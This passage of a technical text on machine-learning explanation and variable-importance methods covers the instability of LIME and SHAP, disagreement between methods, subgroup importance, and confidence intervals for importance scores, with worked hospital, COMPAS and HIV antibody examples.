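Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can answer such questions reliably with enough queries if there is a known limit on how fast the prediction can change. Because of this limit, a prediction that moves by more than a given amount must do so over a range of values, and some randomly chosen test values will eventually fall in that range. In one of their examples, a user checks whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels of an image. Each pixel can change by 5%, and a 1% change in the output counts as a reaction. About 20,000 evaluations are then enough to detect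 a reaction more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together, so exhaustive testing is practical only for a few variables at a time. Testing one variable at a time takes fewer evaluations but misses interactions, such as the one between the patient's age and her unit. A report of such a test should therefore state which variables the analyst changed, over what range, and which stayed fixed.

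### Repeating the explanation and randomising the model

LIME generates its altered cases at random, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. Amoukou and Brunel cite several studies that found this, and another that found very different coefficients for nearly identical cases. An analyst can run LIME ten times with different random seeds and check whether the signs and the leading variables stay the same. If they don't, more altered cases may help. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of altered cases until the explanations barely changed, and settled on 3,000 per case for tabular data.

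LIME's coefficients depend on its settings even when the sample is large. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit records and computed LIME coefficients with two kernel widths, one twice the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. A bank that used LIME to tell applicants which details counted against them could reverse some of its reasons by changing a setting that has no obviously correct value. The analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible widths and report only the findings that hold for all of them.

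Retraining is another source of instability, and it affects exact methods too. If two variables are close copies, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change its order between them, so it cannot be stable. Ranking the variables as tied would avoid the change, but would leave that pair unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when variables are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair, not that its scores add up.

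Randomisation tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed such checks for image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The analyst replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, or retrains the model after shuffling the outcomes between cases, and then recomputes the explanations. If the explanations look much the same, they cannot reflect what the model learned from the real outcomes.

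Passing these tests is only weak evidence that an explanation can be trusted. An exact SHAP calculation gives x₁ a score of zero on every run, and its scores change when the model's weights do, because they must add up to the new prediction minus the new average. The tests can expose a method that is noisy or ignores the model, but they can't show that a stable score answers the user's question. They also don't rule out that someone has manipulated the explanation to hide what the model does.

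### When methods disagree

Many analysts compare several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations in their work at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They counted it as disagreement when methods gave different sets of top variables (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order among the top variables (18).

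Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular, text and image data to measure how often they disagree. One measure was the share of the top k variables that two methods placed at the same rank. For a network that classified news articles, this share was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, with k set to 11 words. Disagreement tended to be greater with more variables and more complex models. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a variable. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole segments of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a case, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

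Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the variable's value, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This would be expected if the two pairs measure different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad describe how a small change in a variable would affect the prediction, while the other two methods also depend on how far the case is from a baseline.

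Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. The explanations were for a network that predicted whether the COMPAS tool would rate a defendant as high risk. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time, when each was offered. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method was better in general, for instance because its paper was newer or its theory more rigorous. About another third were that one explanation matched their intuition.

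Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when looking for errors. One participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who expected prior offences to matter most might have rejected the same explanation as implausible.

Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the disagreement, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The widely quoted figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 people. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that disagreement is a routine problem.

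Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation can be trusted. When a model adds up a function of each variable, SHAP and integrated gradients must give identical scores if they use the same baseline, because both satisfy completeness and linearity. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the user has read the scores correctly.

Before comparing methods, the analyst should check that they are meant to measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends stating the value function whenever Shapley values are reported, because marginal and conditional removal measure different things. The methods should also use the same reference population and units.

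## Finding subgroups in which importance differs

Two analysts who use the same model, method and units of measurement can still get different scores for a variable if they study different patients. In the hospital example, age, biomarker and hospital unit all have a permutation importance of 6.4, but their scores are no longer all equal when each variable is shuffled separately within each hospital unit.

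| Variable | Ward | Intensive care | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Biomarker | 0 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |

The three variables' scores are not tied in either group. The unit scores zero in both because everyone in a group has the same unit, so shuffling it within a group changes nothing. Anyone reporting subgroup scores should therefore name the variable that defines the subgroups, since its own score drops to zero.

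### Why scores differ between groups

The hospital's scores differ because of an interaction in which the unit determines whether age or the biomarker affects the prediction. But importance can differ between groups even when the model applies the same formula to everyone.

A variable's importance can differ between groups because its values are more spread out in some than in others. Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward that uses the ordinary ward formula, 2 × age. Its patients have a mean standardised age of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of other patients. Shuffling age among them gives a score of 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2, compared with 8 on the ordinary ward. Each extra year still adds as much to the prediction, but these patients are closer together in age. If the analyst replaces their ages with those of the hospital's other patients, the score rises to 4 × (0.25 + 1 +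 1) = 9, because the replacement ages are more spread out and lower on average. A subgroup score therefore needs a stated reference population, just as a SHAP value does.

Noise can also make scores differ when importance is measured as a ratio. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define model reliance as the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before it. Age on the ward has a ratio of (1 + 8) / 1 = 9, and the biomarker in intensive care has a ratio of 33. If outcomes in intensive care were noisier, with a noise variance of 4, the biomarker's ratio would fall to (4 + 32) / 4 = 9. The two variables would then have the same ratio, although shuffling the biomarker would still add 32 to the loss and shuffling age would add only 8.

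### When the mix of patients changes

A global score also depends on how many patients belong to each group. If a share p of the hospital's patients are in intensive care, the permutation scores are

- age: 8 × (1 − p)
- biomarker: 32 × p
- unit: 40 × p × (1 − p).

If intensive care grows from 20% to 50% of patients, the global scores change from 6.4 each to 4 for age, 16 for the biomarker and 10 for the unit. The model and the scores within each unit stay the same. Importance measured by refitting changes in the same proportions, to 2, 8 and 5, so the patient mix also affects what the variables add to the best possible prediction. An analyst who saw only the global scores might wrongly conclude that the biomarker had become a better test. Comparing the scores within each unit would correct this.

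A change in the mix can also alter a model's average prediction, although in the hospital the average severity score stays at zero for every value of p. For models whose average does change, *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley rule and the splits of a decision tree to divide the change among subgroups. At each split, it compares the share of cases that went each way before and after the mix changed.

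Suppose a tree predicts 2 for every ward patient, 4 for intensive-care patients with a low biomarker, and 8 for intensive-care patients with a high biomarker. At first, 20% of patients are in intensive care, and half of those have a high biomarker. Later, 50% are in intensive care, and 75% of those have a high biomarker. The average prediction rises from 2.8 to 4.5.

- Changing the size of intensive care first adds 1.2, and changing the share with a high biomarker then adds 0.5.
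- In the opposite order, the biomarker change adds 0.2 and the growth of intensive care adds 1.5.

Averaging over the two orders attributes 1.35 of the rise to the growth of intensive care and 0.35 to its patients' higher biomarkers.

Bewley and colleagues applied this to a tree that predicts California house prices. The average prediction was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference arose because high-income areas had more houses with over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom. For other kinds of model, one tree cannot explain the whole change, so the method leaves an unexplained remainder. Over 250 changes between US states and years in census data, the remainder averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model they tried.

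### A treatment with no average effect

Interactions are particularly important in medicine, where a treatment may help some patients and harm others. Fisher and colleagues prove a formula that relates a treatment's importance for prediction to its effects:

model reliance = 1 + Var(T) / E[Var(Y | T, C)] × Σₜ { (E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = t])² + Var(CATE(C) | T = t) }.

T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and C is the set of other variables. Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes a patient would have with and without treatment. CATE(C), the conditional average treatment effect, is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among patients with the same values of C. The sum has one term for the treated patients and one for the untreated.

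Suppose half of the patients receive a drug at random, and the noise in the outcome has a variance of 1. Half of all patients carry a certain gene. The drug raises the outcome by 2 in carriers and lowers it by 2 in everyone else. The average effect is zero, but the effects have a variance of 4 among both the treated and the untreated. Model reliance is 1 + 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 3, so shuffling the treatment triples the loss.

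A drug that raised everyone's outcome by 2 would also have a model reliance of 3. The 4 in each term would then come from the squared average effect, and the variance would be zero. The score therefore doesn't show whether a drug helps everyone or harms half of its users. Computing it separately for the two gene groups doesn't help, because it is 3 in both, so the analyst has to look at the direction of the effect in each group.

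The formula applies when the error measure is squared error and the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of T and C. It also assumes conditional ignorability and positivity. Conditional ignorability means that, among patients with the same C, treatment is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with and without it. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. A randomised trial can satisfy both assumptions. Hospital records may violate the first, for example if doctors give the drug to patients who look frail and nobody records the frailty.

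Even when the assumptions hold, the score depends on how common the treatment is. If 90% of patients took the drug, Var(T) would fall from 0.25 to 0.09 and model reliance from 3 to 1.72, although the drug's effect would be the same.

A doctor may want to know which variables determine who benefits from a treatment. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, measure this by comparing a patient's expected treatment effect when a variable is known and when it is not. In the drug example, learning the gene changes the expected effect from 0 to +2 or −2. They then test whether the difference is zero for every patient, so that opposite changes in two groups do not cancel.

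Like ordinary importance scores, these measures can fail to show that a variable matters when it interacts with other variables or has near-duplicates. Morzywołek and colleagues add that even a Shapley value is small when a variable has many near-duplicates or is useful only in combination with all the others.

### Scoring groups chosen in advance

If the analyst already knows which groups matter, the simplest approach is to compute the usual score within each one. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) does this for the Shapley shares of predictive performance. It keeps the Shapley formula but replaces v(S) with V(f_S, A), where f_S is the best predictor for the whole population that uses only the variables in S, and V(f_S, A) is its accuracy on the cases in subgroup A. Only the cases used for scoring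 change from one subgroup to another. An analyst could also fit new predictors to each subgroup, which can give quite different results. In the hospital, with the reduction in squared error as V, the scores are as follows.

| Variable | Ward, hospital-wide predictors | Intensive care, hospital-wide predictors | Ward, own predictors | Intensive care, own predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.92 | −1.28 | 4 | 0 |
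| Biomarker | −0.32 | 10.88 | 0 | 16 |
| Unit | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

Age has a negative score in intensive care because a hospital-wide predictor that isn't given the unit uses age for everyone, which improves predictions on the ward and makes them worse in intensive care. The hospital-wide version's scores, weighted by group size, add up to the global ones. The global score for age, for example, is 0.8 × 3.92 − 0.2 × 1.28 = 2.88. This version suits an analyst who wants to know which patients account for a global score. The second version is better for deciding what to measure in intensive care, since the unit is always known there.

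Small groups make either version unreliable. Williamson and Feng warn that uncertainty grows as the subgroup shrinks, and that valid statistical inference for a single case seems difficult or even impossible. In the hospital example, if the biomarker and the noise follow normal distributions, one intensive-care patient's contribution to the biomarker's refitting score has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 24. The score's standard error is therefore about 0.5 with 2,000 patients but 5.4 with 20. Two groups of 20 could easily have scores of 10 and 22 with no real difference between them.

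### Grouping cases by their importance scores

Often nobody knows the relevant groups beforehand. R-LOCO, the regional version of refitting importance that Amoukou and Brunel propose, searches for them in the scores themselves:

1. Train a model with all the variables, and one without each variable in turn.
2. For each case, record how much the loss rises when each variable is missing. This gives every case a list of scores, one per variable.
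3. Use a clustering algorithm to group cases with similar lists.
4. Average the scores within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for all its members.

A new case has no recorded outcome, so the method assigns it to a cluster by comparing its variables with those of each cluster's members. As written, the rule sums the distances to the members, which favours small clusters. Averaging the distances would avoid this.

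In the hospital, if we ignore noise, a ward patient with an age of 1 and a biomarker of 0.5 has scores of 4 for age, 0 for the biomarker and 0 for the unit. An intensive-care patient with the same age and biomarker has scores of 0, 4 and 0, so their scores are far apart. Patients whose relevant variable is close to average are harder to assign to a subgroup. A ward patient with an age of 0 scores zero for age, and an intensive-care patient with a biomarker of 0 scores zero for the biomarker, so both have small scores for both variables.

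If the clusters match the two units, the method gives age a score of 4 on the ward and 0 in intensive care, and the biomarker a score of 0 on the ward and 16 in intensive care. Amoukou and Brunel state that when all the cases in a cluster follow one formula, the cluster's scores do not depend on any other formula. This is true of age and the biomarker but not of the unit, which scores 0.8 on the ward and 12.8 in intensive care because a model without it has to blend the two formulas.

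In the six-variable simulation that the researchers also used to test SHAP and LIME, R-LOCO ranked the active formula's variables in its top two 97% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary refitting. Clustering the cases by their variables instead of their scores gave 89%. R-LOCO's advantage over SHAP is probably smaller than the researchers report, because their figure for SHAP looks too low. In a harder simulation with two switching variables and products of variables, R-LOCO's figure fell to 67%, mainly because the groups were hard to find. It reached 94% when the researchers supplied the correct groups.

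Real data have no correct groups to compare with, so Amoukou and Brunel set the variables that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much a model's performance fell. On diabetes data, R-LOCO's rankings caused larger falls than those of SHAP and two regional methods. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three variables, and another regional method was slightly better for the next ones. This test favours methods that measure importance by loss, and setting variables to zero can create unrealistic cases.

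R-LOCO can also miss groups in which a variable has opposite effects. Suppose a model returns X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Removing either variable makes the best prediction zero, so the squared error rises by X₂² in both groups and the clustering algorithm cannot separate them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording the signed change in the prediction, which is X₂ in one group and −X₂ in the other.

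### Splitting the data until methods agree

Another approach, taken by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) in *GRANITE*, looks for groups in which different importance methods give the same result. Methods disagree because they differ in how they divide interactions and how they treat correlated variables, so they agree in groups that have neither interactions nor correlations.

Their example is the model

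f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄.

X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated.

- X₁ has no main effect, because the positive and negative values of X₂ cancel. Its total effect for a case is 3x₁x₂. If the analyst splits the data by X₂, both effects are 3x₁ in one group and −3x₁ in the other.
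- X₄ has an effect of 2x₄ under marginal removal. Under conditional removal, it also gets credit for what it reveals about X₃. When X₄ is 1, the two effects are 2 and about 2.76. If the analyst splits the data by X₃, the extra credit disappears.

The same splits also change permutation importance. X₂ scores 18 in the whole data set but 0 within the groups it defines, while X₁ scores 18 throughout. In the whole data set, X₄ scores 16 under ordinary permutation and 8 under conditional permutation. Within each group defined by X₃, it scores 8 under both.

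GRANITE finds such splits with a procedure like the one that builds a decision tree. The analyst chooses two measures that ought to agree, such as main and total effects. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting the data into two groups, adds up the remaining disagreement in both, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats this within each group until the groups are too small or the tree reaches its maximum depth, and undoes splits that reduced the disagreement only slightly. In the hospital example, the gaps between the three variables' main and total effects add up to 6.4, and splitting on the unit reduces that sum to zero.

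Herbinger and colleagues applied the method to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington's Capital Bikeshare system. The working-day variable affected the predictions only through interactions, so its main effect was close to zero. The splits showed that rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. After the early morning, temperature was more important than the year on non-working days but less important on working days. In the early morning, none of the variables had much importance.

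They also measured how much disagreement remained on test data as the number of groups grew. The results below are for a model built from a sequence of small trees.

| Measures compared | Up to 2 groups | Up to 4 groups | Up to 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and total effects on predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary and conditional permutation | 26% | 6% | 3% |

These reductions show that a few simple splits can account for most of the disagreement between the measures in this data set. The algorithm chose the groups to make the measures agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct.

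The method works less well when effects change gradually. If a model multiplies two variables that are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting one at zero removes three quarters of the interaction's variance. Splitting each half again removes three quarters of what is left, so some of the interaction always remains. Herbinger and colleagues therefore let the analyst leave interactions between pairs of variables in place. For the bicycle data, this produced one split by working day and left the interaction between hour and temperature to be shown in a plot.

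### Averaging local scores

Many software packages turn local scores into a global ranking by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each variable. This can hide the subgroups that the methods above are meant to find. If the hospital's age and biomarker values follow normal distributions, the averages across all patients are 1.28 for age, 0.64 for the biomarker and 0.57 for the unit. For intensive-care patients alone, they are 0.64, 1.91 and 1.43. A doctor in intensive care who relied on the hospital-wide ranking would look first at age, which is the least important of the three variables for those patients.

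*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared the usual average with other summaries of the same SHAP values. One model used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average, at 0.73, while hours worked per week averaged 0.43. But capital gains were among the three most important variables for only 20% of people, and hours worked for 34%. A few people with very large SHAP values had raised the average for capital gains. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, the difference between the highest and lowest SHAP values.

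The researchers interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the standard ranking in their work. Seven of them then examined a model with the standard ranking and again with three others. They became less certain about what the model had learned, and they used the extra rankings to find places to look for errors. One developer working with health data noticed patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because the values were missing or wrong. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long. For a quick check, the share of cases in which a variable ranks among the top three is easy to understand and less sensitive to extreme scores.

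Averaging signed SHAP values causes another problem, because positive and negative values cancel. In the hospital, all three signed averages are zero.

### Searching for groups with unusual importance

An analyst may want to check whether a variable matters unusually much for some group of people, without knowing which group. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the subgroup with the largest

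importance disparity = | average score in the subgroup − average score in the whole data set |.

The groups can combine several protected characteristics, such as race, sex and age. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,049 combinations when a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. The algorithm instead treats the search as a prediction problem. It looks for a rule, based only on protected characteristics, that selects the cases with the highest or lowest local scores. A penalty keeps the group within a chosen size range, such as 5% to 10% of the data.

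In census data used to predict income, age was on average 225 times as important in one subgroup as in the whole population, as measured by LIME. The factor is this large mostly because the population average is close to zero. The average LIME score for age was about 0.11 in size in the subgroup and 0.0007 overall. The subgroup contained 21% of the data, so the other 79% must have had an average of about 0.03 in the opposite direction. The subgroup's average was therefore about four times as large as everyone else's, and the change of direction is worth investigating.

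Their study of data used to evaluate COMPAS is more informative. They trained a random forest to predict re-arrest within two years. The number of prior offences had much higher SHAP values in a subgroup that made up about 9% of the training data and was defined largely by being a Native American or African American man. The model was about 1% less accurate for this subgroup, with a false positive rate about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy there by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing prior offences from the original model reduced the disparities somewhat, but made its predictions noticeably worse. The finding might also prompt someone to ask whether police treat these men differently, which would affect both the recorded offences and the re-arrests.

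Searching many groups almost guarantees that some will look unusual by chance. If an analyst tests 1,000 groups with no real differences and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, about 50 will appear to differ. The search picks out the most extreme of these, and averages vary most in small groups. Chang and colleagues therefore set a minimum group size and use data held out from the search to calculate the disparities they report. They also checked for false discoveries by running the method on artificial data with equal importance in every group. In about half of their comparisons, groups defined by a single characteristic had disparities about as large as groups defined by several, so a short list of single-characteristic groups, chosen in advance, is a sensible place to start. Analysts can then use confidence intervals to check whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would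 produce.

Even a real difference in importance is not evidence of unfairness. Chang and colleagues say this, and their results support it. One COMPAS subgroup with an unusual score for age had a false positive rate 40 percentage points above that of the whole data set, while another's was 7 points below. In the hospital, age has a permutation score of 8 on the ward and 0 in intensive care, but the model is equally accurate in both.

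Importance scores can also fail to reveal unfair treatment. If the hospital's model added 3 points to every intensive-care patient's score, it would overestimate severity for all of them, but the permutation importance of age and the biomarker within the unit would not change.

In some cases, a fair model has to give variables different importance in different subgroups. Chang and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students in a minority group tend to study mathematics, while those in the majority tend to study finance. A model that selects finance students in both groups uses the same variable for everyone and misses the bright students in the minority.

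## Moving from a fitted model to a claim about the population

The hospital's original model is as accurate as any model could be, so its refitting scores describe both the model and the patients. Real models have flaws, so a score can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the patients. Before using a score to make a claim about the patients, an analyst has to ask whether the score concerns a fitted model or the population and, separately, how uncertain it is.

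| | Single number | Number with a confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Permutation importance on one test set | A range for how much this model's loss would rise over all future cases |
| Population | A refitting score that stands in for the best possible predictors | A range for how much the best possible predictor would lose |

Adding a confidence interval to a claim about a model does not make it a claim about patients. In the model that does not use the biomarker, the biomarker's permutation score is exactly 0 and its confidence interval has zero width, even though the biomarker predicts outcomes in intensive care.

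Burk and colleagues add a target between the fitted model and the population: the learner, which is the training procedure. A variable's importance to the learner is its average importance across the models the procedure would produce from new samples of a given size. This measure would suit a hospital that retrains its model every year.

### Two targets, each with an interval

Williamson and colleagues, in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the population target as

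ψₛ = V(f₀) − V(f₀,₋ₛ).

V measures how well a predictor performs in the population, f₀ is the best predictor that can use all the variables, and f₀,₋ₛ is the best one without the variables in s. The set s can contain one or more variables. The importance can't be negative, because f₀ doesn't have to depend on a useless variable.

The analyst chooses V. Each of the hospital's variables has an importance of 3.2 with squared error and 3.2 / 7.4 = 0.43 with the share of variance explained. For yes-or-no outcomes, V can be the share of correct predictions or the AUC, the probability that a random case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random case without it. In one of Williamson and colleagues' simulations, the more useful of two variables had an importance of 0.236 with the share of correct predictions and 0.221 with the AUC, while the other had 0.136 and 0.105, respectively.

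Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, chose a fitted model as their target:

Δⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) − L(Y, f(X)) | training data].

The training data, and therefore both models, stay fixed, and the average runs only over new cases. The model f is an ensemble that averages many small models, each trained on a "minipatch", a random subset of the cases and of the variables. This makes it easy to leave things out:

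1. Train a model on each of several hundred or more minipatches.
2. Predict each case by averaging only the models whose minipatches did not contain that case.
3. Predict it again, using only those models that also lacked variable j.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and average the differences over all cases. Their spread gives the confidence interval.

The method needs no separate test set or retraining. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes the intervals as needing almost no extra computation once the ensemble is trained. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) extends the method to ensembles that choose their minipatches adaptively.

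The result depends on the training data, the type of small model and the size of the minipatches. Suppose each minipatch in the hospital example contains two of the three variables and enough patients to find the best predictor for those two. No small model then uses all three variables, and the average of the models has a squared error 1.78 above that of the best overall predictor. If any one variable is left out, only the models that use the other two remain, and the excess error rises to 3.2. Each variable therefore scores 3.2 − 1.78 = 1.42. This score is correct for the ensemble but is less than half of the population importance.

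### The gap between the two targets

Under squared error, the difference between the two targets has an exact formula. For any predictor f that uses all the variables,

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − f₀)²] + E[(f − f₀)²].

There is no third term, because the best predictor's errors average zero for every combination of the variables. The last term is the excess error, the amount by which f does worse than the best predictor. The same equation holds for a model without variable j and the best predictor without it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

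fitted-model importance − population importance = E[(f₋ⱼ − f₀,₋ⱼ)²] − E[(f − f₀)²].

The gap is the excess error of the model without the variable minus the excess error of the full model. If both models are equally far from their best versions, the gap is zero, even if both predict poorly.

Suppose the hospital fits a linear model without interactions. The best such model is 1.6 × age + 0.8 × biomarker, which has an excess error of 3.2.

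| Variable removed | Population importance | Excess error without the variable | Excess error of the full model | Importance to the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.2 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Biomarker | 3.2 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Unit | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

The linear model can't use the unit to switch between formulas, so it predicts just as well without the unit. Data from more patients would narrow the intervals around 2.56, 0.64 and 0 but wouldn't move them closer to 3.2.

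Zhao and Williamson, in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, derive this formula and show when the gap becomes negligible. For both models, the typical distance between the model's predictions and those of its best version must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. The gap consists of squared distances, so it then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling error shrinks. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. Under some further conditions, the minipatch method and the population method then give the same answer in large samples, with the same uncertainty.

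### A simulation with a known answer

Zhao and Williamson tested both methods on 200 simulated data sets with a yes-or-no outcome. Each had 1,000 cases and 60 variables, only two of which affected the outcome. Those two were equally important, each with a population value of 0.0710 in squared error. The fitted-model value was 0.0708 for a logistic regression, which matched the way the data were generated, and 0.0571 for a linear model, which did not.

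The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the population value. MPLOCO is Zhao and Williamson's name for the minipatch method.

| Method | Type of model | Average estimate | Intervals containing 0.0710 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLOCO | Logistic regression | 0.0692 | 92% |
| MPLOCO | Linear | 0.0588 | 58.5% |
| MPLOCO | Strongest random forest | 0.0540 | 8% |
| Population method | Logistic regression | 0.0720 | 88% |
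| Population method | Linear | 0.0619 | 90% |
| Population method | Random forest | 0.0592 | 57.5% |

With the linear model, MPLOCO's estimates were close to that model's own value of 0.0571, and 86.5% of its intervals contained that value. The population method's average estimate with the linear model was also too low, so using this method did not remove the effect of a poor model. Its intervals reached 90% coverage because they were about three times as wide as MPLOCO's.

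The random forests did worst. MPLOCO's intervals for the strongest forest contained its own reference value, 0.0690, only 11% of the time. The reference is a single number, while the true target changes with each training sample, which could explain some of the misses. But the average estimate was also too low by nearly four standard errors. An analyst with 1,000 cases and a default forest can't assume that a 95% interval will contain either target 95% of the time.

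### Which parts of HIV-1 predict resistance to an antibody

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralises many variants of HIV-1. Whether it works on a particular virus depends partly on the amino acids in the virus's outer protein. In *Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features*, Magaret and colleagues (2019) studied 611 laboratory viruses made from infected people's blood samples. They wanted to narrow down the variables for the analysis of two prevention trials.

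One importance score averaged the usual measures from several algorithms on a scale from 0 to 100. For random forests the measure was loss of accuracy, but for two other algorithms it was how often the algorithm selected the variable across 1,000 random splits of the data. It is hard to say what property of the viruses this average estimates.

Zhao and Williamson reanalysed the data with both of their methods. They arranged about 800 amino-acid variables and other information in 14 overlapping groups. The outcome was whether a low concentration of the antibody halved the virus's ability to infect cells. Both methods used logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and measured what a group adds to all the others.

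The methods agreed on three groups near the top:

- the antibody's binding footprint
- the sites where the virus attaches to CD4, the receptor it uses to enter cells
- sites with enough exposed surface.

Both methods also gave little importance to the virus's geometry, cysteine counts and geographic origin. But MPLOCO gave a relatively high score to a group of sites where sugar molecules may attach, while the population method ranked it lower. Zhao and Williamson suggest that these sites were useful to the fitted ensemble, perhaps because they carried some of the same information as other groups. MPLOCO's intervals were also generally narrower, and more of them excluded zero.

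The methods agreed less on single variables within the binding footprint. Their top-20 lists overlapped only in part, though both included positions 463, 465 and 466 of the protein. Many of the population method's intervals included zero, as expected if neighbouring sites carry the same information and no single site is indispensable.

The agreement on groups is more convincing because Williamson and colleagues had earlier found the same three near the top using a different measure of importance. They measured what each of 13 groups adds to geographic region alone, using AUC and a weighted combination of many algorithms. But both analyses used the same 611 viruses, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

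Overlapping groups can also hide differences. Zhao and Williamson simulated 14 groups, three of which shared the useful variables. Both methods identified those three in all 500 data sets, but MPLOCO gave them identical scores. To predict without the first group, MPLOCO uses only small models that contain none of that group's variables. This excludes every model that contains the second or third group, so it compares the same models for all three.

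### What a zero or non-zero score implies

Scientists often want to know whether a variable has any association with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues distinguish unconditional association, where the variable gives some information about the outcome by itself, from conditional association, where it adds information to what all the other variables provide. They work out what each importance score implies about these two kinds of association, assuming that the analyst knows the score exactly.

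| Score | Result | Conditions | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Not zero | Among cases with the same outcome, the variable is independent of the others | Associated by itself |
| Permutation | Zero | As above, plus independence from the others overall and the best model under cross-entropy | Not associated by itself |
| Conditional permutation | Not zero | None | Associated given the others |
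| Conditional permutation | Zero | Best model under cross-entropy | Not associated given the others |
| Refitting | Not zero | Best models under squared error or cross-entropy | Associated given the others |
| Refitting | Zero | Best models under cross-entropy | Not associated given the others |
| Variable used alone | Not zero | Best model under squared error or cross-entropy | Associated by itself |
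| Variable used alone | Zero | Best model under cross-entropy | Not associated by itself |

Cross-entropy is a loss for models that predict probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.

The two-coin example explains the surprising condition in the first row. The outcome is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads (XOR), so neither coin is informative by itself. A perfect model has a squared error of 0. Shuffling one coin's values makes half of the predictions wrong and raises the error to 0.5. The permutation score is therefore 0.5 for a variable that has no unconditional association with the outcome. Independence between the variables does not prevent this, because once the outcome is known, one coin determines the other.

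Refitting the model without one coin gives the right conditional importance. The best prediction is then always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the coin's score is 0.25. A coin used alone scores 0, which is also right. An analyst who tested each variable only on its own would discard both coins, and with them all the information about the outcome.

Zero scores are harder to interpret because squared error is minimized by predicting the average. A patient's hospital unit, used alone, scores 0 under squared error, but the outcomes have a variance of 5 on the ward and 17 in intensive care, so the unit carries some information about them. Cross-entropy would detect this difference, because the best model under that loss predicts the whole distribution of outcomes.

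In practice nobody knows whether a model is the best possible. Conditional permutation seems to avoid this problem, because interpreting a non-zero score doesn't require the model to be the best possible, but it does require correct replacement values.
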